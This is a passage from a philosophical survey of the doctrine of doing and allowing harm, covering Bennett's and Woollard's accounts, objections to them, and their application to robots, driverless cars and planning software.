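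Influence also seems to run in the other direction, from causal judgments to moral ones. Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that the difference between acting and omitting affects moral judgment mainly by affecting what people regard as the cause. But Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, found that the order of an act's good and bad effects changed whether people classified it as a killing, while the agent's intention changed whether they judged it wrong. This suggests that people did not reach their moral judgments by first deciding whether the act was a killing.

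Some critics also suspect that intuitions about doing and allowing harm come from the way people weigh losses and gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the doctrine with an older experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. People seem to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and whether they see an outcome as a loss depends on the starting point they compare it with.

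Kamm answers with the case of a driver who is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes arrives, and can reach the hospital in time only by running over someone in the road. All six stand to lose their lives, yet it still seems wrong to run the one over. She also holds that, except when a harm has more than one sufficient cause, the right starting point is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. Camilla Colombo objects that one cannot identify this starting point without already accepting some account of doing and allowing. For example, if a doctor does nothing today, a patient on a respirator lives, but if the doctor had never done anything, the patient would already be dead.

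## Can the ways of moving be measured? From bodies to lists of actions, 1995 to 2020

Bennett's test avoids Colombo's objection because it compares what the agent did with everything else the agent could have done at the time, rather than with one alternative, such as doing nothing. But the test works only if it makes sense to say that most of those alternatives would have led to the upshot. Judith Jarvis Thomson questioned this in a 1996 review of *The Act Itself*, and Woollard has heard the same doubt in conversation many times.

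We need no measure to compare two regions when one contains the other. Every way of walking slowly northwards is also a way of walking northwards, so the region for walking northwards must be larger. But the ways of pushing a vehicle and the ways of not pushing it do not overlap, and because both regions are infinite, we cannot compare them by counting. In the 1980 lectures, Bennett saw no hope of measuring colours, since nobody knows whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue". Movement looked more promising, because space and time have agreed units.

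### Pairing movements with echoes

Bennett assigns equal areas in the square to two descriptions of a movement if they are equally specific. For example, "drifting north-east at 5 miles an hour" gets the same area as "drifting south-west at 7 miles an hour" if both allow the same margin of error in direction and speed.

This is why each near miss in Stayback takes up as much of the square as the successful movement it resembles. Bennett calls the near misses "echoes" and pairs one with each of the few dozen kinds of successful movement, so that no two echoes overlap. Each successful movement has many other possible echoes, so the failed attempts alone fill more of the square than the successes do.

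Woollard first objects to the idea of equal specificity. We can compare how specific two descriptions of an object's position are by comparing the volumes within which they place it. But a bodily movement involves many parts moving in different ways, and ordinary descriptions mention different parts. It is unclear whether a description of a leg's speed is as specific as an equally precise description of an arm's speed, and even less clear how either compares with "he walks northwards". Bennett had admitted that some descriptions are not comparable, but he thought his method did not need to compare them.

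The method may also contradict itself. "He moves his head upwards" and "he moves his head downwards" seem equally specific, so they should get equal areas. But a more detailed list of what the rest of the body could do might contain many more movements that leave the head lower than higher.

One could require every description to state what each part of the body does at each moment. The descriptions would then be comparably specific, but a few dozen of them would probably not cover the ways of moving a rock, and nobody could write out the echoes in this form to check that they match. Only descriptions of single, completely specific movements are sure to match, and there are infinitely many of those. Pairing them proves nothing about size, because mathematicians can pair every number on the infinite number line with a number between 0 and 1, with none left over on either side.

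Pairing would work if the behaviour space were finite, and Bennett argued in *The Act Itself* that it is. Agent does not control the wind, gravity or the temperature of his blood, so any variation in how he could move comes from his brain. The brain has finitely many neurons, each with finitely many relevantly different states, so one can measure a region by counting its points. Woollard replies that an analysis of action and omission should not depend on a controversial claim about the brain. She also points out that pushing a vehicle takes time, and a two-second push depends on the state of the brain throughout those two seconds. Unless time comes in smallest units, even finitely many states can follow one another in infinitely many ways.

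### Covering the space with balls

In 2011 Woollard kept Bennett's square but replaced his way of measuring it. She describes a movement by how the length of each muscle changes over time. She numbers the muscles under the agent's direct control from 1 to N. For muscle n, fₙ(t) is its length at time t minus its length at the start. If the right biceps is muscle 1 and contracts from 8 units to 4 in five seconds, then f₁(5) = −4. The whole movement is a function f whose value at each time t is the list (f₁(t), f₂(t), …, f_N(t)).

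She then defines the distance between two movements, f and g:

d(f, g) = √( Σₙ ∫ (fₙ(t) − gₙ(t))² dt )

The integral covers the period of the movement, which counts as one unit of time, and the sum covers all N muscles. Two movements are close if each muscle has nearly the same length in both for nearly the whole period. If two movements differ only in the biceps, which is 2 units longer in one of them throughout, the distance between them is 2. If that difference lasts only a quarter of the period, the distance is 1.

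An r-ball around a movement contains every movement less than r away from it. For any set of movements S, let Mᵣ(S) be the smallest number of r-balls that cover S, where the balls may overlap. Woollard's rule is that S₁ is larger than S₂ if and only if, for some positive number α, Mᵣ(S₁) > Mᵣ(S₂) for every r between 0 and α. On a flat page, the r-balls are discs. If covering one shape takes more discs than covering another at every radius below some limit, the first shape is larger, although both contain infinitely many points.

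The rule requires that finitely many balls cover each set. If two sets both needed infinitely many, comparing the numbers of balls would fail in the same way as counting points. Woollard proves that a finite number is always enough, because muscles can stretch or contract only so far and only so fast. If we divide the period into slices so short that no muscle's length can change much within one, and list closely spaced lengths across each muscle's range, every possible movement stays close to a pattern in which each muscle keeps one listed length during each slice. With 10 lengths and 10 slices, a single muscle has 10 billion patterns. Finitely many balls around the patterns therefore cover the whole space, even though it contains infinitely many movements.

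To check the rule on Stayback, Woollard takes all the kicks that would move the rock into the vehicle's path. She reduces the extension of certain leg muscles by the same amount, at the same moments in every kick, so that the foot stops just short of the rock. This keeps the distances between the kicks the same, so the failed kicks need as many balls as the successful ones. In effect, they are Bennett's echoes, but guaranteed to equal the successful kicks in size. Agent could also use a hand, but he has few limbs and the same procedure works for each. Since the failed attempts are only a small part of all the movements that leave the rock where it is, most of the ways Agent could move would not put it in the vehicle's path.

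Woollard does not think anyone does this calculation before calling something an omission. A dog can catch a ball without knowing physics, and she suggests that people detect the relative size of regions in a similar way. If so, the measure should also match what people say about other movements.

### Moving fast

Alexander Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, describes a simple case in which Bennett's test gives a result that he thinks "seems quite wrong". Suppose that a runner can move in any direction at any speed up to M. His possible velocities fill a disc of radius M, and those no greater than M/2 fill a disc with a quarter of its area. The other three quarters are velocities above half his top speed, so the test counts the fact that he moves that fast as negative.

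Pruss considers only movement along the ground, but the same reasoning applies to a diver, who can also move up and down. The diver's possible velocities fill a ball of radius M, and a ball with half that radius has an eighth of the volume. Velocities above half the top speed therefore take up seven eighths of the ball.

Bennett could reply that a fact is negative only if its region is much larger than the rest, and that three quarters or seven eighths is not enough. But the share grows as the speed threshold falls, and velocities above a tenth of top speed take up 99 per cent of the disc and 99.9 per cent of the ball. Bennett might not mind this, since he already accepted that "Henry moves" is a negative fact, and moving at a tenth of one's top speed is not much more than moving at all.

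Bennett has a better reply in his own example of drifting objects. On Pruss's disc, the region for drifting at 7 miles an hour is 40 per cent larger than the region for drifting at 5 with the same margins, whereas Bennett gave them equal areas. If every range of speeds of the same width gets the same area, moving at more than half speed takes up exactly half the space, and Bennett's question has no answer, which is better than having the wrong one. But this reply depends on describing a velocity by its speed and direction. Someone who described it by its northward and eastward components, with equal margins for each, would get Pruss's result, and the idea of specificity does not favour either description.

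Woollard's paper appeared nine years before Pruss's case, but we can apply her measure to it. On the disc, the number of small balls needed to cover a region is roughly proportional to its area, so the fast region is still about three times as large as the slow one. The difference is even greater in her own space, which contains movements of muscles over time.

Suppose that, over a short period, the only limit on each muscle is its top speed. Call a movement slow if no muscle ever exceeds half its top speed. Halving every change in muscle length turns the set of all possible movements into the set of slow ones and halves all the distances between them. Covering the slow movements with balls of radius r therefore takes as many balls as covering all the movements with balls of radius 2r. Halving the radius of the balls multiplies the number needed by about 4 on a disc, and by about 2ᵏ in a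 space with k dimensions. Movements that can change at any moment do not have a fixed number of dimensions, so the slow ones become a vanishing share of the total as the balls shrink. The fact that some muscle exceeded half its top speed is therefore negative by an enormous margin.

This makes the case of Henry and the motion detector harder for Bennett to explain away. Suppose the detector ignores slow movements and kills Bill only if Henry moves some muscle at more than half its top speed. Henry can stretch, scratch and turn round without harming anyone. If he leaps out of his chair, both Bennett's test and Woollard's measure imply that he merely lets Bill die. Bennett cannot attribute people's disagreement to a prejudice about keeping still, because Henry does not have to keep still to save Bill.

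### Three movements and a list of actions

The count also gives odd results for agents who can do very little. Woollard describes a nearly paralysed man who can make only three movements. He can leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it down further, and either way of pressing sets off a button that calls a nurse. Two of his three movements would call the nurse, so by Bennett's test he seems to call her by omission. The covering measure gives the same result, because once the balls are small enough to contain only one movement each, it just counts the movements.

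Woollard replies that the problem disappears if we attend properly to what makes a movement possible. We could develop this reply by counting the movements the man could make if he were not paralysed, since few of those would press the button. But his actual abilities determine whether he is relevant to an upshot at all. A man who cannot move his legs does not allow a vehicle to crash by failing to kick a rock into its path. "Possible" would therefore need one meaning when we ask whether he is relevant and a wider one when we ask whether his relevance is positive or negative.

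A machine that chooses from a fixed list of actions is in a similar position, but it has no unparalysed body to supply the missing movements. Bennett and Woollard did not apply the count to machines, but the simplest way to do so is to replace the square with the list and count actions instead of movements.

Suppose a robot stands beside the vehicle in Push and can wait, read or push. Pushing is one of three actions, so if the robot pushes, the fact that it pushes is positive and the robot makes the vehicle crash. Now suppose a programmer replaces "push" with "push gently", "push hard" and "push with the left arm", each of which would send the vehicle over the cliff. Pushing now accounts for three of the five actions, so the fact that the robot pushes is negative and the robot merely allows the crash, although the robot's body, the slope and the vehicle are unchanged.

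Bennett could say that neither one in three nor three in five is lopsided enough to give an answer, but a programmer could make the share lopsided in either direction by changing the list. Listing 30 ways of pushing would raise it to 30 in 32, and listing 30 things to read instead would lower it to 1 in 32. Woollard handles the Sassan case by applying the count to the relevant fact instead of the upshot. That does not help here, because the relevant fact is that the robot pushed.

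Human actions also come in many variants, but this does not cause the same problem. In Woollard's example, people can propose marriage by kneeling, by writing a message in the sky or by hiding a ring in a dessert. The square includes all these movements from the start, however they are described, whereas a robot's list includes only the actions someone put on it. The movements that amount to proposing are also far fewer than those that do not.

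### Choosing the weights and the time window

A designer could keep the verdict from changing by giving each action a weight and dividing it among the action's variants. If waiting, reading and pushing each have a weight of one third, the three kinds of push get one ninth each, and pushing still has a total weight of one third. But someone has to decide which actions are variants of the same action. Bennett criticised Quinn for relying on kinds of action without explaining what they are, and this weighting relies on them too.

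For a robot with arms, the designer could avoid that decision by applying Woollard's measure to the movements of its joints, because adding a name for a particular kind of push would not change the space of movements. The designer would still face the problem of fast movement, and the measure would not apply to a program that sends payments or deletes files. Bennett acknowledged a similar gap in his own account, since directing one's thoughts is behaviour that need not involve movement. He thought this mattered little in practice because such behaviour plays a small part in people's lives.

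Bennett also considered measuring the space by probability or by difficulty, but he could not make either work. If the space were measured by probability and the robot pushed vehicles on nine occasions out of ten, pushing would take up most of the space, and its pushes would count as allowing harm because it pushed so often. Difficulty looks better because it would give less space to harder actions, but pushing a button that releases a vehicle may be no harder than reading.

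Another possibility is to measure what the agent could do with his resources. Bennett compares three ways a man might leave an African village without a thousand dollars. In Suit, he brings a lawsuit that deprives the villagers of money they would otherwise have had. In Cancel, as in McMahan's Impoverished Village, he stops his accountant's mistaken gift. In Nohelp, he does not give the money. Measured by movements, his relevance is positive in Suit and Cancel and negative in Nohelp. Suppose instead that the space represents what he could do with his money, divided equally among buying bonds, giving it to his children, building a swimming pool and giving it to the village. Not giving it to the village then takes up three quarters of the space, so his relevance in Cancel is negative, as it is in Nohelp. Bennett found this measure natural, but he saw that it was made to fit these three cases,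 and he could not find a general version.

The designer must also choose a time window. Suppose the robot acts once a second and the vehicle will crash if the robot pushes at any point. In two seconds the robot can perform nine sequences of actions, five of which include a push. In ten seconds it can perform 59,049, of which 58,025 include a push. The table gives the verdict in each case under the rule that an agent allows an outcome if more than half of its options would lead to it.

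| Actions | Window | Weights | Share with a push | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, read, push | 1 second | Equal | 33% | Does |
| Wait, read, three kinds of push | 1 second | Equal | 60% | Allows |
| Wait, read, three kinds of push | 1 second | Pushes share one third | 33% | Does |
| Wait, read, push | 2 seconds | Equal | 56% | Allows |
| Wait, read, push | 10 seconds | Equal | 98% | Allows |

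Bennett looks only at the moment when Agent pushes the vehicle or, in Stayback, the last moment when Agent could still have used the rock. A designer could copy this and consider only a single step. But some harms require a series of steps, none of which is enough by itself. And for an agent that is already giving aid, the verdict may depend on whether the period considered starts before or after the aid began.

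If the designer chose the weights and window to give the right verdicts in clear cases such as Push and Stayback, the verdicts would justify the count, and the count could not settle a disputed case. A better justification would explain why the size of a region matters. Bennett's explanation is that a large region is more likely to contain a way of behaving that puts little burden on the agent. If burden is what matters, a planner that already rates the burden of each action can look up the least burdensome harmless option without counting.

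Woollard (2010) offers another reason, arguing that people more easily notice a harm that depends on their plan. This would favour giving the most weight to whatever the agent would probably do if it dropped the plan. But the argument depends on the limits of human attention. Woollard compares checking every foreseeable consequence of an action with picking out every common English word with "w" as its fourth letter. People cannot reliably do this even if they know all the words, but a short program can. A planner that checks every consequence in its model would find the harms it allows as easily as the harms it does, so this reason for treating them differently would not apply to it.

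## Substantial facts and what belongs to whom: Woollard's account, 2013 to the present

Counting possible movements can show at most whether a fact about an agent's behaviour is positive or negative, not that a death came about through that fact. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, kept Bennett's distinction but gave it a smaller role in an account that starts from Foot's idea of a harmful sequence. On this account, an agent does harm if a fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm. The agent merely allows the harm if every relevant fact about the agent's behaviour is only a background condition for the sequence.

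Woollard develops the account with four cases. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once, and Victor is trapped on a hillside. In her version of Push, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob pushes it down the slope onto Victor. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach hospital too late, so he drives on. In the two Drive-Away cases, a parked car stands between the rolling boulder and Victor, and Bob drives it away. The car is Bob's in one case and Victor's in the other.

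She assumes that Bob does harm in Push and when he takes Victor's car, and that he merely allows harm in Non-Interpose and when he takes his own car. She expects some readers to disagree about the cars, and defends these verdicts with her moral argument.

### Which facts can be part of a sequence

Someone explaining Victor's death in Push would say that Bob pushed the boulder and it rolled down the hill and hit Victor. Woollard calls a fact substantial if it is by nature suited to be part of a sequence, as the boulder's rolling is. A wall would have saved Victor, but its absence is a non-substantial fact. Such facts are normally just background conditions, as this one is.

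Positive facts are substantial, but negative facts are substantial only if some further feature makes them so. Bennett's test covers an agent's movements, but Woollard also has to classify facts about boulders and cars. She suggests extending the test to anything for which the phrase "most ways it could be" makes sense. Most of the places a car could be are outside the boulder's path, so the fact that it is not in the path is negative.

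This extension needs a range of possibilities to compare. Woollard counts it as a positive fact that the temperature is over 28 degrees Celsius, according to *Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2015 book of the same title. That is plausible for the weather in England, but nearly all physically possible temperatures are higher than 28 degrees.

*Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair 2015) explains that the book also counts a negative fact as substantial if it is contrary to normal presuppositions, the things people take for granted. This explains Foot's example of the actor who spoils a performance by staying away. People take it for granted that actors turn up, but not that the rest of the town will walk on stage. Similarly, if Smith puts on a mask and uses a device to suck the oxygen out of Jones's house, Jones dies from an absence, but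 the absence is substantial because people presuppose that houses contain oxygen.

A substantial fact about the agent is not always part of the harmful sequence. The fact that Bob drives his own car away is positive, but it matters to Victor's death only because it leaves the boulder's path clear. If the boulder had been too big for the car to stop, the driving would have been irrelevant. For Woollard, one fact is relevant solely through another if it would be irrelevant unless the other were relevant. Whatever is relevant solely through a background condition is itself a background condition, so Bob merely allows Victor's death.

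Woollard holds that the same reasoning does not apply to Victor's car, because the missing protection is Victor's own. The car's absence is therefore more than a mere condition. It is relatively substantial, meaning that it can be part of the sequence leading to this particular upshot. If plants later grew where the car had blocked the sun, its absence would be only a background condition for their growth. Someone who secretly takes Fred's parachute before a jump likewise does him harm, even though a missing parachute is an absence.

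A relevant fact about an agent's behaviour is therefore part of the sequence if and only if it meets two conditions:

- it is substantial or relatively substantial;
- it is not relevant solely through a fact that is neither.

The agent does harm if at least one relevant fact about the agent's behaviour meets both conditions, and merely allows harm if none does. The table shows how the conditions apply to Bob.

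| Case | Fact about Bob | Fact through which it matters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | He pushes the boulder (positive) | The boulder rolls into Victor (positive) | Does |
| Non-Interpose | He does not drive into the boulder's path (negative) | Bob's car is not in the path (negative) | Merely allows |
| Drive-Away, Bob's car | He drives the car away (positive) | Bob's car is not in the path (negative) | Merely allows |
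| Drive-Away, Victor's car | He drives the car away (positive) | Victor's car is not in the path (negative but relatively substantial) | Does |

Both definitions also require the agent to be "suitably relevant" to the harm. People don't usually say that someone did harm if the sequence depended on a string of unlikely coincidences or ran wholly through another person's independent will. Elizabeth I still killed Mary, Queen of Scots, although a subordinate carried out the execution. Woollard explains that his will was not independent, since he killed Mary because Elizabeth had ordered it.

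### Whose barrier it is

McMahan had asked who provided a barrier, whether it was already working and whether it needed more from its provider. Woollard thinks what matters is whether the barrier uses the agent's body or belongings. She imagines a version of Impoverished Village in which the interest on a man's bank account goes to the village every month. The villagers have lived on it for over a year, and he does not have to do anything to keep it coming. In her view, he still merely allows harm if he withdraws the money, although he may owe the villagers some notice.

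*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* answers the suspicion that malice explains people's judgments about Burning Building. It describes an agent who moves a net from under a falling man because he needs it to save his own wife from another fire. The agent's motive is the same whoever owns the net, but Woollard thinks that he merely allows the man's death, permissibly, if the net is his own, and does harm, impermissibly, if it belongs to the falling man.

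The verdict is less convincing when an agent takes back his own property for a trivial reason. If he pulled the net away to protect its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call it murder. Woollard attributes this reaction to the separate distinction between action and inaction, which she also considers morally important.

Belonging, in Woollard's sense, is a moral relation and requires less than legal ownership. A car that Bob has rented or borrowed from a neutral third party belongs to him for the time being, although he may not sell it. A barrier that a third party meant the victim to use counts as the victim's, and so does an unclaimed natural barrier that the victim is obviously using. Other barriers provided by third parties or by nature count as the agent's. These conditions lead to McMahan's verdict on the enemy in Burning Building, because the firefighter meant the jumper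 to use the net.

The rule about natural barriers implies that Agent merely allows the crash in Kick if nobody has claimed the rock. If a passenger had put the rock there in case the vehicle rolled, Agent would do harm by kicking it away. People may not agree that Agent merely allows harm when the rock is unclaimed. Most participants in the experiment by Barry and colleagues said that a culpable John did harm by removing a rock with no stated owner, though many may have answered that way because they blamed him.

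### What it takes for a body to belong to someone

Woollard's moral argument begins with Quinn's claim that a man has no real say over his body if others may injure him whenever they would gain more than he would lose. Under such a morality, killing him would still be wrong when he would lose more than others would gain, but only because of that difference, not because he had any authority over his body. Quinn concluded that a body belongs to a person only if his say over what happens to it can override the greater needs of others.

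The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the right must therefore lapse when its holder wants it to. If it were just as wrong to harm the man at his own request, he would have no special say. But morality can't give priority to everyone's wishes about their own lives, because those wishes conflict. For example, Susan may wish to marry Paul, who does not wish to marry her. Quinn argued that rights against interference must have priority over rights to aid, because the reverse would be incoherent.

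That still leaves Howard-Snyder's complaint that other rankings, such as one that favours the upper half of the body or one that favours children over adults, would also give people some say. To answer it, Woollard develops an observation of Kamm's about two drivers. One swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and so avoids imposing on the pedestrian. The other swerves into a tree to save someone's life, and so bears a cost for that person's sake. Woollard infers that there are two ways of imposing on a person:

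- **Causal imposition:** an agent causally imposes on a victim if the agent's behaviour is suitably relevant to an effect on something that belongs to the victim, and a sequence of substantial facts leads from the agent's action to that effect.
- **Normative imposition:** a potential victim normatively imposes on an agent if morality requires the agent to make some substantial fact about the agent's body or resources hold for the victim's sake.

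Doing harm imposes causally on the victim, while a requirement to prevent harm imposes normatively on the agent by putting the agent's body or possessions at someone else's service. The doctrine of doing and allowing protects people from both kinds of imposition, because it generally forbids doing harm even when every alternative would require a significant sacrifice, and permits allowing harm when preventing it would require one.

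Woollard argues that nothing belongs to a person without both protections. She draws on the legal scholar A. M. Honoré, who included the rights to possess and use a thing among the rights of ownership. In *The New Trolley Problem*, she argues that her laptop is not really hers if others may use it whenever they want, or if she must type out strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it would burden her.

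Woollard's answer to Howard-Snyder depends on the limits of a person's authority over her own body. If a sudden storm soaks someone, a bystander who doesn't share a spare umbrella has not infringed that authority. If her authority required others to prevent harm to her as strictly as it forbade them to harm her, it would extend to their bodies, because they would have to use them to protect her. Their authority would likewise extend to her body. A system that protected only the upper half of the body would avoid this result but would leave anyone free to use the lower half.

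A critic could reply that people's bodies belong to them only in a weaker sense that is neutral between doing and allowing. Woollard calls this relation belonging* and objects that it does not leave people free to use their bodies for their own purposes. Under belonging*, everyone would also have to accept injury whenever it prevented greater injury to others, so each body would again seem to belong to the community.

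Both protections have limits. Woollard's car still belongs to her if she must use it to take someone having a heart attack to hospital, even if doing so seriously damages it. Other people may speak near her even though their voices make her eardrums vibrate. But if the protections disappeared whenever something important was at stake, they would be mere tokens. She therefore thinks Bob may let Victor die to save his own life but may not kill Victor to save it.

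Woollard also thinks that authority over one's body matters more than authority over other possessions. This could explain why removing one's own net is harder to justify than never providing it. A rule against removing the net makes demands only on the agent's property, whereas a rule requiring him to fetch it also makes demands on his body.

The argument also answers Bennett's claim that the difference between positive and negative facts obviously has no moral importance. Requiring a person to make a positive fact true confines them to a small range of behaviour, while requiring them to make a negative fact true leaves almost everything open. But Henry in Immobility 1 is still a problem for this reply, because he can save Bill by making almost any movement. Requiring him to move would hardly restrict him, yet people still think he merely lets Bill die by sitting still.

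Some readers object that whether someone does harm should not depend on a moral relation such as belonging. Woollard replies that belonging makes a difference in too many cases for us to dismiss them as distortions. In McMahan's case Theft, a man snatches a wallet to pay for an operation that would prevent his disfigurement. The owner chases him and takes it back, and seems merely to allow the disfigurement. If the wallet had belonged to the man who needed the operation, taking it from him would have done him harm.

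The argument is partly circular, because belonging determines whether some removals count as doing harm, and a constraint against doing harm is part of what belonging requires. This does not affect Push, where the chain of positive facts is clear without settling who owns the boulder. But because of the circularity, the account cannot resolve a dispute about whose barrier it is. Woollard accepts this, and says that disagreements about whether a case is a doing or an allowing are often disagreements about what belongs to whom.

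Woollard concludes that if anything belongs to people, some version of the doctrine is true. Rejecting every version therefore means accepting that nothing belongs to people, not even their own bodies, which she thinks is highly implausible. A consequentialist can accept that implication, but it is harder to accept than the bare claim that killing is no worse than letting die.

Most people think it is worse to destroy a rare tree than to let it be destroyed, although nothing belongs to the tree. Woollard explains this solely by the agent's protection from normative imposition. The tree's value gives everyone a reason not to destroy it and not to let it be destroyed, and this protection can defeat that reason only when saving the tree would burden the agent. Her account also implies that someone may destroy one rare tree to save several, whereas killing one person to save several is wrong.

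The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more recent objection by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill (2021), who argue that almost anything people do may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is especially hard to justify, people should then apparently be as passive as possible. Woollard could exclude many of these harms because they depend on unlikely coincidences, but she leaves open exactly what suitable relevance requires. Charlotte Unruh replied in 2023 that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour increases someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand.

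### The trigger again

Schaffer's point that a trigger works by removing a barrier is a problem for Woollard too. If Bob shoots Victor with his own gun, the sear that holds back the spring belongs to Bob. On Woollard's account, its removal should therefore be a mere condition for Victor's death, and Bob should count as merely allowing the death.

Woollard replies that the sear is more than a barrier. Without it, the spring would not be under pressure and Victor would be in no danger. She therefore amends the account so that a non-substantial fact about the agent's resources is relatively substantial if the resource is part of the harmful sequence. On the amended account, Bob does harm, because he makes his own device injure someone instead of just withdrawing its protection.

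The amendment seems to help with two earlier cases. A dam holds back the water that later drowns the villagers, but without the dam there would be no reservoir. Someone who blew up his own dam would therefore do harm. The same may be true of an executioner who opens his own trapdoor, since the trapdoor holds the prisoner over the drop that will kill him. McMahan's rule seemed to imply that this executioner merely allows the death.

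### Blair's three concerns

Jacob Blair finds the moral argument convincing but doubts that the analysis covers every clear case of doing harm. His first concern is that normal presuppositions vary from place to place. In Woollard's case Brake Cable, a woman tired of car thieves removes the brake cable from her car, and a thief steals the car and dies in a crash. On Woollard's account, she does harm because people normally presuppose that cars have brakes. Blair imagines a neighbourhood where owners often remove their brake cables and thieves knowingly take the risk. The account then seems to imply that she merely allows the death, and Blair thinks this implication is false.

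He also describes a war zone where armies have for years used bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air. An absence of oxygen no longer surprises anyone there, so a person who sets off such a bomb would seem merely to allow the victims to suffocate. On Woollard's treatment of natural barriers, however, the air counts as the victims' because they are using it, so its absence is relatively substantial whatever anyone expects.

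That answer does not help with Brake Cable, because the cable never belonged to the thief. Woollard might extend her amendment about the gun by treating the whole car as the resource that kills him. It is also less clear than Blair suggests that the woman does harm to a thief who knew the car might have no brakes.

In *Scottish dentistry and broken promises*, Sneddon (2021) raises related objections. He argues that a negative fact can be suited to be part of a sequence even when it fits people's presuppositions, and that when it is contrary to them, that need not be what makes it suitable. The war-zone case supports both points, since the victims' use of the air seems to matter more than anyone's surprise at losing it. Sneddon also thinks that appealing to presuppositions misses an important part of how people ordinarily understand doing and allowing.

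Blair's second concern is absences in the middle of a sequence. In his case Landslide, a rock would stop a car before it reached a cliff. Someone pushes the car, which sets off a landslide that sweeps the rock away, and the car goes over the edge with its passenger. The death depends on the absence of a rock that did not belong to the passenger, so the pusher might seem merely to allow it. Blair considers the reply that the push also works through positive facts, such as the car's rolling. But a telephone call that cancels a gift also works through positive facts, such as what the accountant types into a computer.

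Woollard answered him with her test for whether a fact is relevant solely through another fact. If someone else had moved the rock at the last minute, the passenger's death would still have depended on the push. In Impoverished Village, if the absence of the money had not depended on the telephone call, the villagers' deaths would not have depended on the call either. So only the call is relevant solely through an absence.

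Blair replies with a case in which Smith stabs Jones in the heart, and Jones dies because blood no longer reaches his brain. The death depends on Smith only because the absence of blood flow does, so by Woollard's test he seems merely to allow it. Blair considers whether the absence is contrary to normal presuppositions, and objects that stabbings might be common. He does not consider that the heart belongs to Jones. Since non-substantial facts about a victim's own resources are relatively substantial, Smith does harm however common stabbings are. This answer to Blair does not extend to a tree that dies because someone cuts away a ring of bark and starves its roots, unless things can belong to a tree.

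Blair's third concern is pre-emption. As Blair understands Woollard, it is enough if some intermediate fact depends counterfactually on the agent's conduct and the harm depends on that fact. Woollard does not require the harm itself to depend on the conduct. This can explain why Sassan kills Victor. Sassan's bullet is in the air only because he fired, and if Baxter stands down once Sassan has fired, Victor's death depends on the bullet.

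But suppose that Jones has rigged a gun so that, if its owner decides not to shoot, it will fire at exactly the moment the owner would have fired it. The bullet would leave the barrel either way. Woollard suggested to Blair that a more detailed description will always reveal some intermediate fact that depends on the agent, such as the pressure of a finger on the trigger. Blair answers that someone could design a more elaborate back-up to match any such description.

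This objection is harder to answer than the others because it does not depend on who owns anything. A back-up could make the owner's finger press the trigger if he decided not to. Woollard could try to describe relevance without counterfactuals, but Blair doubts that this is possible unless the sequence is a continuous causal process in space and time, which Woollard denies it must be. Ned Hall's idea of production would supply such a process, but triggers are a problem for production.

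Later work has turned to victims who depend on the agent's body. Reed and Hershenov's *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass* (August 2026) criticises a discussion paper by Kingma and Woollard on whether a pregnant woman can do harm to her fetus. According to Reed and Hershenov, Kingma and Woollard count an action as a standard doing of harm when its moral profile is similar to that of Push. Reed and Hershenov point out that a fetus, unlike the victim in Push, depends on the agent's aid. Harm in pregnancy therefore trivially differs from harm in Push, but they think this difference proves little by itself.

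### Agents without bodies of their own

Woollard's argument gives one reason for constraining an agent from doing harm and another for permitting it to allow harm. The first clearly applies to a driverless car, because a pedestrian's body belongs to the pedestrian whatever is about to hit it, but it is less clear that the second does. Woollard imagines a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital when a pedestrian is trapped in the road. She thinks the car should have to stop, even though the passenger will die if it does.

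It is less clear whether anyone does the harm if the car drives on. Woollard thinks the driver of an ordinary car does harm if it skids into a pedestrian while he is too frightened to swerve, because people treat the car as an extension of his body. Nobody has quite the same relationship to a driverless car. She suggests people may need conventions about whose action the car's behaviour counts as, or may decide to treat the car itself as an agent.

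The permission to allow harm is harder to transfer to driverless cars, because a car's body does not seem to belong to it as a person's does. Woollard follows the philosopher Christian List, who argues that machines without conscious experience can have only rights that serve the interests of beings who matter in themselves. She applies this to Geoff Keeling's case, in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car can brake and let the crowd die, or hit the motorcyclist and save the crowd. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene.

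Woollard agrees that this would be too much to ask of a human driver, even if hitting the motorcyclist were permissible. But if the car is empty, nobody has to put their body at anyone's service. The programmers have to decide how the car will respond anyway, and programming it to intervene need not take more work than programming it to brake. The owner might object to losing the car, but permissions to withhold property are weaker than permissions to withhold one's body. Society could make such interventions a condition of allowing driverless cars on the road.

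If the car has passengers, requiring it to block a crash would put them at risk, although they would not have to do anything. Woollard concludes that they are protected by a constraint against harming people by using the vehicle they are sitting in, and no longer by a permission to allow harm.

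## Rules written for planners and causal models, 1994 to the present

A programmer who wants a driverless car to obey a constraint like Woollard's has to write it in a form software can check. Computer scientists have mostly used two formalisms, planning tasks and causal models. In a planning task, software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a rule can reject sequences that do harm. In a causal model, equations link the variables that describe a situation, and a rule can compare what happened with what would have happened if one variable had been different.

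### The trolley as a planning task

A planning task has state variables, an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and an effect, which changes some of the variables. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel extended this standard format so that a program could judge plans morally. They added outside events, which occur at fixed times whether or not the agent acts, and an empty action, which changes nothing. They also gave each fact and action a number, which is negative if the fact or action is morally bad.

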